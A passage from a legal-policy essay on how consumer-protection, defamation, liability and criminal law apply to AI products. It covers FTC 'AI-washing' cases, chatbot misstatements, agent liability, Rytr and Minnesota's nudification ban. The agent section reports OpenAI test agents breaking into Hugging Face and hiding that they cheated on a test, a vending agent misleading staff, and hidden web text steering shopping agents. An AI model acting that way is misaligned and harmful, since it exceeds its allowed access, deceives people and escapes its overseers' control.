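The two rules also affected whether the FTC could recover money for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the part of the FTC Act the agency had long used for this purpose allowed only injunctions. The agency can still seek refunds in court from a company that breaks one of its rules. Both of these rules are older than the AI boom.

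But hardly any money was left to recover. In August 2024 one of Air AI's owners emailed several customers that the company was "completely out of cash", yet it kept selling licences. At least four plaintiffs sued that year, and the defendants defaulted in at least three of the suits. The FTC sued on August 25, 2025, and asked for an emergency order the same day. By February 2026 the defendants had signed a settlement, which the agency filed for a judge's approval on March 24, according to the FTC's *Unopposed Motion to Enter into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026).

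The Air AI settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 because the defendants could not pay. They must pay the $50,000 within 60 days, and the suspension holds only if their sworn financial statements were truthful, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies*.

Fifty thousand dollars is 0.28% of the judgment and 0.26% of the $19 million the company allegedly took. If the FTC divided it in proportion to what customers had paid, a customer who paid $30,000 would get about $79.

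The FTC gave two different figures for the largest individual loss. It wrote in its complaint that customers lost as much as $100,000, which matches the top price of a licence, but put the figure at $250,000 in its press release about the suit. The complaint is the better source because the agency would have had to prove its allegations in court.

The case therefore gave customers almost no compensation. The permanent ban on selling business opportunities is much more valuable. It binds the three owners personally, so they cannot escape it by starting a new company, and a judge who has signed the order can punish them for contempt if they break it. On the FTC's figures, Air AI took in a little over $600,000 a month on average. If the ban prevented even one such month, it would save people about twelve times as much as the settlement returns to them. That estimate is generous, because the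 company was out of cash in 2024 and was probably selling less by the end.

But the ban does little to deter other sellers. The owners of Air AI are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell doubts that liability alone will work partly because some defendants are in this position. A seller who expects to spend the money before the FTC acts mainly risks losing a business that was going to fail anyway.

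### Two administrations and several states

Cases like these continued after the change of president. The FTC began the DoNotPay case under Lina Khan. After Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, it announced the Workado and Air AI cases, each by three votes to none. In January 2026 it settled with Growth Cave, which had told customers that its software would automate almost all the work of running an online course. But users had to upload their own advertisements and write their own messages, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026). The firm noted that the settlement forbids misleading promises about AI in nearly the same words as the 2025 orders against Ascend, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, which all came from Khan's sweep.

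The White House had told the FTC to review earlier cases for legal theories that burden AI innovation. The agency cited that instruction when it withdrew its order against Rytr, CFO Dive reported, but it kept suing companies for lying about their own products. There seems to be no political support for letting companies sell AI products that don't do what they claim.

Customers also did better in some of the other cases. A court put Ecommerce Empire Builders under a receiver during the case, and in May 2025 the company and its owner agreed to hand over assets for refunds, according to the FTC. How much victims recover seems to depend heavily on whether someone freezes the money early.

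State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer protection laws without federal action. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. He concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. In August 2025 he opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over chatbots presented as mental health tools.

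State officials are particularly interested in AI products sold as substitutes for licensed professionals, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). It cites a law firm's analysis that treats Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI as a landmark. States have an advantage here because they also license doctors and lawyers, so they can act against an unlicensed "doctor" without first proving that its advice was bad.

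### Would a duty to test have caught them sooner?

The FTC was slow in all three cases.

| | In use by | FTC announced its case | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" slogan** | January 2022 | September 2024 | 32 months |
| **Workado's accuracy claims** | November 2022 | April 2025 | 29 months |
| **Air AI's sales claims** | February 2023 | August 2025 | 30 months |

Workado had taken down the advertisements ten months before the announcement. The delays came from the time it took to notice the problem, investigate it and negotiate. A gap in the law cannot explain them, because it was already illegal to make these claims without evidence.

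Some people want AI companies to prove their products work before selling them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make DoNotPay audit its system before deployment. The FTC (2025) refused in a letter because it thought the duty to have evidence for every claim was enough. In the Workado case, EPIC (2025) asked for testing by an independent third party, arguing that the average consumer cannot check a claim about accuracy. The final order did not require such testing.

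A law that made every seller of AI test its product before selling it would overlap heavily with substantiation, which already requires a company to have evidence before it makes a claim. The law would add something if a seller made no claims about how well its product works, because substantiation would not apply, or if an outsider had to approve the test results before the product went on sale. But these three sellers all made such claims, and a company that ignores one duty to gather evidence will probably ignore another if nobody checks.

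Workado is the best case for outside testing. Someone could have run a few thousand pieces of marketing copy through its detector in an afternoon and found that its accuracy was far below the advertised 98%. But the tester would have needed to choose the right text, since the same model did very well on research abstracts. The results would also have gone out of date as new chatbots appeared. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), standards for reliable evidence of AI performance are still developing.

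DoNotPay would have been harder to test, because it claimed to cover two hundred areas of law. The State Bar of California had already opened an investigation in November 2021, almost three years before the FTC acted, under the state's ban on practising law without a licence, a rule that applies in advance. In January 2022 DoNotPay's chief executive promised to stop calling the service a robot lawyer. The Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023, but the slogan was still in the Apple and Google app stores that November.

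A software test would probably have made little difference with Air AI, because its most expensive lies were about earnings and refunds, which such a test can't check. The Business Opportunity Rule already required the company to give each licence buyer a document at least seven days before the sale, listing any lawsuits against it, its refund policy and earlier buyers the customer could phone. These disclosures are an excellent way to expose fraud, but Air AI didn't provide them.

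Existing AI-specific rules would not have helped much either. The EU AI Act requires testing of high-risk systems, but a consumer legal chatbot, a detector for marketing copy and a telephone sales agent would probably all fall outside that category. The argument for testing in advance is stronger where a bad product does more than waste money, because an order issued two and a half years later does little for people who have already been harmed. EPIC cites an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose maker advertised accuracy of 76% to 83%. A later study of 27,000 patients put it at about 63% and found that the system had missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

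For sellers like Air AI, a more promising rule is the general requirement in some states that certain sellers of business opportunities register before they start and post a bond. Dishonest sellers may not register, just as Air AI ignored the disclosure rule. But a missing registration is quick to prove, so a regulator could act on it without waiting for evidence that the software fails. If the seller has posted a bond, a third party guarantees the money, so cheated customers can claim it even after the seller has spent everything else.

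## False statements and harmful acts that no person ordered

DoNotPay, Workado and Air AI chose the words of their own advertisements. But companies also give the public AI systems that write text nobody at the company has read, and some of it is false. a16z argues for punishing harmful use on the premise that people cause the harm. Under that approach, enforcers have to look for a guilty person, even though sometimes nobody wanted the false statement made.

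### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out the discount once the trip was over. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund on November 17. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

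In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, held the airline liable for information its chatbot gave a customer. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that a company is responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

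The claim that succeeded was negligent misrepresentation, a tort much older than chatbots. Moffatt had to prove that:

- Air Canada owed a duty of care, which it did because it was selling a service to a consumer;
- the statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- the airline made it negligently;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it;
- relying on it caused a loss.

Air Canada was liable whether or not anyone there knew what its chatbot was telling customers. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The tribunal seems to have made two addition errors, which together cost Moffatt $20.

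The decision is famous, but it does not bind any court, and the airline defended itself badly, submitting no evidence about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care but did not say how much care would have been enough. A company that could show months of testing might do better. Still, the case shows that general law can deal with a false statement that nobody ordered, at least when a business makes it to its own customer. The retired teacher in the invented case might have a similar claim against the investment firm if its sales agent made up a government approval for the course.

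### When the falsehood is about someone else

Moffatt read the false statement and lost money by relying on it. In a defamation case, the statement usually damages the reputation of someone other than the reader. Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI after a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary included an invented accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew it was false.

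A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, describes its reasons:

- **The reader:** Someone in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the output as fact. The lawsuit was more recent than ChatGPT's data, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about errors.
- **Negligence:** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He argued that it was negligent to release a product known to invent things, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was.
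- **Actual malice:** Because Walters was a public figure, he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. OpenAI's expert called its efforts to avoid errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this.
- **Damages:** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm.

Goldman thought the lawsuit was too weak to settle much. But he noted that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in bringing such cases. He also noted that OpenAI is big enough to set the industry standard by which courts would judge it.

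The reliance on disclaimers is the least satisfying part of the ruling. A disclaimer can protect readers by making them doubt what they read, but readers less sceptical than Riehl may ignore it, and the person being defamed may never see it. The court's reasoning on negligence is more persuasive, though a better-prepared plaintiff might still succeed by showing what careful developers do and that the defendant did less.

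Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, appears to have a much stronger case than Walters. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, alleging that Google's AI systems had produced the false claim. If its account is right, people believed the claim and the company lost money, which Walters could not show. If the court treats the company as a private party, it will not have to prove actual malice.

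Cases like this fit badly with a16z's proposal that courts presume users liable for whatever they prompt a model to produce. Under a literal reading, courts would presume that the customer who looked up Wolf River was liable for the model's output.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a harder case to prove because he is a public figure. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let his case against Google proceed in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). He lists 22 AI outputs from August to October 2025, including false reports that he had sexually assaulted women and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them are true.

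Unlike Walters, Starbuck says he complained before any of the 22 outputs, in letters sent to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. American law requires him to trace actual malice to particular people at Google who were responsible for the publication, so showing that the model was unreliable will not be enough. But if those people read his letters and did nothing, he may be able to show that they knew about the problem.

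Starbuck's other, much odder evidence is an "admission" he got by questioning the chatbot. It said that it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people like him. Google objected that he wants the court to believe the chatbot on this point while insisting that it invents everything else. Adams let the allegation stand because Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible at this stage, and she left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later. The admission is probably weak evidence, since the model could have invented Google's motive just as it allegedly invented the crimes. Starbuck had also brought a similar case against Meta, which he later dropped, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

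Section 230 is unlikely to protect AI companies from liability for false statements their own models generate, because it covers information that somebody else provides. The law professor Eugene Volokh discusses this in *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026).

German courts have been much quicker to hold companies responsible. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The summaries had tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* reports that none of the linked sources supported the connection (Stanciuc, 2026). Each further violation could cost Google up to €250,000.

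German law usually holds a search engine liable for other people's false statements only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court refused to apply that rule because an AI Overview makes new statements instead of listing what others have written. It also reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet but don't need AI summaries, so Google had less claim to special treatment, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). The court rejected the idea that users must check the summaries themselves. It also reasoned that people harmed by machine-generated falsehoods would otherwise have no remedy, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

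The Munich court relied on general law and found that the EU AI Act did not apply to the facts. Google said it would appeal, and a Google spokesperson quoted in Security Management said the decision was not yet final. The publishers' case was easier than an American claim for damages, because a German court can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding them at fault. Such an order protects the publishers in future but doesn't compensate them for customers they have already lost.

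### Agents that sell and agents that shop

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as sending emails, placing orders and making payments, with little supervision. Reed and colleagues distinguish between the goal, which the user sets, and the means, which the agent works out. An agent instructed to sell more courses might lie to do so, even though the instruction contains no lie.

Anthropic tested its Claude model as an agent by having it run an office vending machine, asking it only to stock the machine, set prices and make a profit. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, recount that it sold metal cubes below cost and misled staff, at one point offering to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Users could easily manipulate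 it, and employees talked it into steep discounts. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act assumes a person stands between an AI system and its effects.

Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, thinks the matter is simpler. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he complained that people describe agents in human terms to shield companies from liability. When a tool does what someone tells it to do, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He added that if lawmakers eventually write new rules, they should not listen only to the largest AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, infers from Ferguson's remarks on audit trails that businesses will need detailed records of who authorised each task and what limits they set.

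Ferguson's tool does what someone told it to do, so his example leaves out the hard case. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, point out that the law does not make people responsible for everything their agents or machines do. Responsibility often depends on whether a person could have foreseen the problem and what precautions they took. That is a serious objection to a negligence claim, but a weaker one to a deception charge under Section 5, where the FTC asks whether the company's practice was likely to mislead consumers. The FTC may narrow that charge, though, if it adopts its July 2026 proposal to excuse some errors caused by technical limits.

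Shopping agents raise a different problem, because the AI acts for the buyer. In July 2026 the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argued in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that consumer law assumes a person is doing the shopping. Bans on false advertising, loan-cost disclosure rules and trademark law are all meant to help a person choose. If an agent buys running shoes while its owner sleeps, no person reads the advertisement or the label.

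Suppose a shoe shop hides text in its web page that makes AI shopping agents rank its shoes first. Deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act is judged from the standpoint of a reasonable consumer, who in this case never saw the text. The FTC could argue that the shop misled the shopper through her agent, much as it could if the shop had lied to her human assistant. It could also call the practice unfair if it cost shoppers enough money. General law can therefore probably deal with this, though the FTC would be trying out a new theory.

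Bartholomew and Becher are more convincing when they argue that disclosure rules do little if the agent ignores the information. They also worry that a large retailer's agent will favour the retailer's own goods, and that customers will find this harder to notice than bias in a human salesperson. If the retailer advertises such an agent as impartial, that is ordinary deception. If it makes no such promise, the case is less clear, and a new rule might help.

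They propose that lawmakers require:

- standardised labels, checked by outside auditors, showing which sources an agent consults and whether it favours affiliated sellers;
- a right to move one's preferences and history to a competing agent;
- an off button for purchases with personal or political significance, such as gifts.

They would also have these laws expire unless legislators renew them, since the technology may change unexpectedly. The labels seem the most useful of the three for preventing deception. The off button is mainly meant to preserve the human side of shopping, and many agents will presumably have one anyway.

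An agent may also buy the wrong thing. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template from the United Nations' trade law commission that countries can adopt, generally makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions. But Reed and colleagues note an exception if the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A shopper whose agent ordered one expensive pair of shoes would probably have to pay for it, but a shop that received an order for 400 pairs from a private customer should have asked whether the order was a mistake.

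It's similarly unclear how American payment rules apply when software makes a payment. Regulation E limits what consumers lose when someone makes an unauthorised electronic payment from their account, but it generally excludes payments by a person to whom the consumer has given the card or password. In *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation calls on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule, to clarify that people who authorise an agent do not give up all their rights to dispute errors. This small AI-specific change to a general law would protect shoppers without requiring them to sue.

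### The missing guilty mind

Whether general law can deal with something nobody ordered depends largely on the state of mind it requires.

| Law | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove about the defendant's state of mind |
|---|---|
| **Deception under Section 5** | Nothing |
| **Negligent misrepresentation** | No knowledge or intent, but a failure to take reasonable care |
| **Defamation of a US public figure** | Knowledge that the statement was false, or reckless disregard for the truth |
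| **Wire fraud** | Intent to defraud |
| **Federal hacking law** | Intentional access, with awareness of the facts that made it unauthorised |

An AI agent can do everything that a fraudster or hacker does without any human having the intent that the law requires. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the incident to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 joined a shared message board, and roughly 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to conceal it, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

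Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators to take any of the long reports on the incident and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The substitution matters because American law generally holds a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's intent counts as the company's, but an AI agent is not an employee and has no intent that criminal law recognises.

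The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is therefore a poor fit for hacks that no person ordered. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not consider a charge under the current law. But Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued in the same article that only the first company whose agents carried out such a hack could plead ignorance, because after several such incidents AI companies know what their agents may do.

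Kajunju's argument is good evidence that a company whose agents break out was careless, perhaps even reckless. It is weaker proof that anyone intended to enter a particular victim's computers, because a company can know that its agents sometimes break out and still hope they won't.

The same reasoning applies to fraud. If the investment firm's agent invents a government approval once, no human at the firm has lied. If fifty customers complain and the firm leaves the agent running because sales are good, a prosecutor could argue that the firm has adopted the lie. Starbuck's letters to Google would serve a similar purpose. The intent gap is therefore widest for the first victim and should narrow if people complain and the company records the complaints.

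In the Hugging Face case, enforcers and campaigners have mostly turned to laws that do not require proof of fraud. The FTC opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. It reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and agents' escapes from test environments. An unfairness case would need substantial injury to consumers, but the most obvious victim is another company. On September 29 the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an injunction rather than damages, and that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" while acknowledging that the breach was a serious incident.

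Ohm thinks state negligence and product liability law, and the bans on unfair and deceptive practices, may apply to the incident. But he expects years of confusing case law and would prefer a clear statute. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

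Either proposal would close part of the intent gap, but neither is aimed at an agent that talks someone out of her savings.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and imposes strict liability, so a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence or intent.

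But the Directive does not cover purely financial loss, such as Moffatt's overpayment. Its recitals, which explain how to read it, list pure economic loss among the harms that do not trigger liability by themselves. The Directive provides compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. If a defective agent deleted someone's family photographs, she could claim the cost of recovering them, but if it emptied her bank account buying worthless courses, she could not use the Directive to get the money back.

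The Directive may be of little help even when a false statement causes physical injury. Its recitals also state that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A patient who follows a chatbot's dangerous advice will presumably argue that the software was defective, while the developer will argue that the chatbot only supplied information. Courts have not yet decided which argument is right.

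People in the EU who lose only money must therefore rely on other law. Since 2022 the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has required member states to give consumers remedies, including compensation, against traders who mislead them. People can also sue under national contract or tort law, where they may have to prove that the company was at fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such lawsuits easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

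## Is the maker of a tool liable for its users' lies? Rytr and Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Someone who posts a fake review intends the lie but may be hard to find, while the company whose software wrote the review is usually easy to find and may have profited from it. American authorities have tried two ways to hold such companies responsible for what their users do. The FTC used the general ban on deceptive and unfair practices against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, and gave up the case fifteen months later. Minnesota passed a statute that forbids companies to offer one function, making fake nude images of real people, but a federal appeals court has put the statute on hold.

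### A tool that writes reviews

Rytr sold subscriptions to a website that used AI to write text, including reviews and testimonials. The FTC alleged that users could generate detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little effort, and that Rytr's records showed some had generated hundreds or thousands of them.

The agency published its complaint in September 2024, in the same sweep as the DoNotPay case. The law firm Parker Poe (2025) notes that Rytr had not posted any reviews itself. The agency charged that Rytr had acted deceptively by giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers, and unfairly by offering a service likely to "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews" (quoted by Wiggin and Dana, another law firm).

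Rytr settled without admitting liability and accepted a ban on offering AI services that generate reviews or testimonials. According to the FTC, the ban applied to services dedicated to that purpose or promoted for it, so Rytr could apparently have kept a general writing assistant that drafted a review when a subscriber asked for one. Parker Poe describes the ban more broadly, as covering any AI product capable of generating reviews or testimonials.

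The three Democratic commissioners made the settlement final on December 16, 2024. The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, each wrote a dissent and joined the other's. According to JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability*, they objected that Rytr had neither misrepresented anything nor given its customers anything inherently deceptive to use on consumers. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, paper, printers and any other tool someone might use to create a false advertisement.

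Ferguson became chairman the next month. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun in the Biden years as well as finished cases, and to seek to change or cancel orders where appropriate, as Reed Smith explains. Rytr was the first case in which the FTC acted on the plan, according to Inside Privacy.

On December 22, 2025, the FTC announced that it had set the order aside, with Ferguson and Mark Meador casting the only two votes. Rytr consented, so nobody argued for keeping the order. No court has ruled on the 2024 theory or on the agency's reasons for dropping it, and a future commission could revive the theory.

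### When a supplier answers for its customers' deception

The means and instrumentalities doctrine is decades old, and Ferguson's FTC accepts it. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), a federal appeals court held that those who give others the means to mislead the public violate Section 5 themselves. In its 2025 order, the FTC recognised at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable on this basis, and found that the complaint against Rytr described none of them.

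A supplier can be liable if it gives sellers deceptive marketing material that they use on consumers. A manufacturer might send shops price tags with a "regular price" that nobody has ever charged. The FTC found that the complaint did not allege that Rytr had created such material, only that its customers might have done so with its tool. The complaint also did not identify any false review that anyone had used.

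The pencil comparison is weakest here because a pencil does not compose anything. If a subscriber typed only a restaurant's name and got back a paragraph praising the lamb, the claim about the lamb came from Rytr's system. The FTC could have argued that Rytr supplied false statements, not just a way to write them. Rytr would have replied that it supplied a draft, which an honest customer would correct to describe what she had eaten.

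A supplier can also be liable if its product is inherently deceptive, as counterfeit safety certificates are. The FTC quickly ruled this out because it had acknowledged in the 2024 complaint that people could use the tool to write a first draft that they then edited. Someone who writes slowly or in a second language may well want such help with an honest review.

Finally, a supplier can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to violate Section 5. This rule probably matters most to AI companies, since few of them sell a product with no honest use. It is also the rule the complaint came closest to satisfying, because it alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. But it did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that these users were deceiving anyone, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

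The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reads the order to mean that the maker of a neutral tool is liable only if it knows or has reason to know of the unlawful use. That reading is about right for a truly neutral tool, though the order does not list its three situations as the only ones.

The unfairness charge, which did not depend on what Rytr knew, failed because the complaint gave no facts showing that the service had injured consumers or was likely to. In 2025 the FTC also found no evidence for the 2024 majority's assertion that the service had little or no legitimate use, and pointed out that this assertion contradicted the complaint's own description of the tool. It added that consumers benefit from new tools even though almost all tools have illegal uses. The order did not discuss whether shoppers can avoid the harm from fake reviews, a point on which the 2024 majority had the much stronger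 argument.

### The majority's best case

The 2025 order is convincing about what the complaint left out, but less convincing about how people were probably using Rytr. Reviews influence what people buy, and shoppers can't tell a fluent fake from an honest opinion. Sellers who once had to pay people to write fake reviews could now generate them for the price of a subscription.

The heaviest users also seem unlikely to have had an innocent purpose. Hardly anyone has honest opinions about a thousand products, and a review is of little use to a seller until someone posts it. A marketing agency might draft reviews for a client's real customers to edit, but probably not thousands of them. Likely injury is enough for an unfairness charge, so the majority could reasonably have treated the volume of reviews as evidence that they were meant to deceive buyers.

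The remedy was also modest, since Rytr could keep the rest of its business. Unlike Rytr, a pencil maker doesn't advertise its product for writing testimonials and has no record of what customers write with it.

But the ban on Rytr's review feature was so narrow that it probably did little good. By December 2025, anyone who wanted fake reviews could use general-purpose chatbots instead, which the order did not cover. The order also took the feature away from Rytr's honest users. That is a better reason for dropping the order than the comparison with pencils.

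The FTC can still pursue businesses that use fake reviews, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Mondaq (2025) reports that the agency was warning companies about possible violations of its new Consumer Review Rule around the time it set aside the Rytr order.

### Which facts would have made Rytr liable?

Each row below adds one invented fact to the FTC's complaint. The results are predictions from the reasoning of the 2025 order.

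| Added fact | Likely result |
|---|---|
| **Customers posted the reviews, and the reviews were false** | This supplies the missing injury for the unfairness charge but does not show that Rytr knew. Liability is possible but doubtful, because the tool's benefits still count in Rytr's favour. |
| **One account requested 2,000 five-star reviews of the same hotel, each from a different guest** | Rytr had reason to know. Liability is likely if its staff saw the requests, and arguable if the company merely stored them. |
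| **The hotel's rival sent Rytr proof that the account was posting fakes, and Rytr kept serving it** | Rytr actually knew. Liability is very likely for the reviews it generated for that account afterwards. |
| **Rytr advertised "five-star reviews, no customers needed"** | Rytr promoted the deceptive use. Liability is very likely. |
| **Rytr sold finished testimonials from people who did not exist** | Rytr supplied deceptive material itself. Liability is very likely. |

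Proof of publication would show only that someone had used the tool to deceive, which is also true of every popular word processor. An ignored complaint is much more damaging, because the company can no longer say it did not know about the customer in question. Robby Starbuck's letters may matter for the same reason in his defamation case against Google.

The advertising example resembles *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a copyright case about file-sharing software. The Supreme Court held that a company that distributes a device with the aim of promoting infringement is liable when users infringe. Ferguson quoted the case against the FTC's theory in his Rytr dissent, and Minnesota has since relied on it to defend a law that binds toolmakers. Both can draw on it because the Court gave weight to the scale of the copying but based liability on the company's purpose.

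A knowledge test can also put a company at a disadvantage for reading its users' requests, because it may discover a fraud and become liable if it goes on serving those users. A company that never looks can plead ignorance. The words "reason to know" limit this advantage, but the Rytr order does not specify how closely a company must examine its own records. Much of the evidence would have been outside those records anyway, on the shopping and travel websites where people post reviews. The FTC could have compared those reviews with Rytr's records more easily than Rytr could.

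In the invented case of the investment course, the developer of the underlying model would probably not be liable under this test, because it knew nothing about the course. The maker of the telephone sales agent would be more likely to be liable if its own staff had set up the cloned voice and the false promise.

### Minnesota forbids a function

A legislature can avoid arguments about what a company knew by banning anyone from offering a particular function. Minnesota did this in May 2026 when it banned "nudification" technology. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)* describes the ban as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technologies that enable it.

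Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, an image or video is "nudified" if:

- someone alters or generates it to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show; and
- the result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software must not let users do this, or do it for them. Nobody may advertise such a service. Victims can sue for punitive damages and up to three times their actual damages, including mental anguish. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

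Minnesota's statute never mentions AI. It exempts software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so it doesn't cover conventional photo editors and in practice mainly targets AI tools. This is a clever way to avoid defining AI. The statute doesn't address what the company knew or intended, so a company may be liable even if a user got past its safeguards. The European Union has also banned nudification apps, and the European Commission announced that the AI Act's prohibition began to apply in December 2026.

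At a legislative hearing in February 2026, three women described what happened after a man they knew and trusted used nudification software on their photographs. One had been his friend for more than 20 years, and said he had done the same to over 80 other women. Another missed two months of work and went into debt while trying to recover and help find the other victims.

These women knew who was responsible, but more than half of victims do not, according to testimony cited in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state argues that criminal laws against users work only if the police can identify a person within the state's jurisdiction, and that removal laws work only after someone has seen the image. It also argues that the injury begins when the software makes the image, before anyone shares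 it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is suing the state. Its Grok Imagine tool generates and edits images. In its complaint, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made over 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and it counted 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 205 suspended accounts. Some investigations are presumably unfinished, and one person can hold several accounts, but the figures support the state's claim that punishing users is not enough.

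A ban on a tool can change the product before a court rules on the ban. xAI had changed Grok's image tools for users in Minnesota before a judge decided whether to block the law, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. Prosecuting individual users would not have changed the product for a whole state. But such a restriction may take lawful features away from people who never misused them.

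### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the ban violates the First Amendment because it restricts speech based on content and covers a great deal of lawful expression. The company says that it already forbids users to make nude images of real people without their consent, and it has begun suing users who allegedly got around its safeguards.

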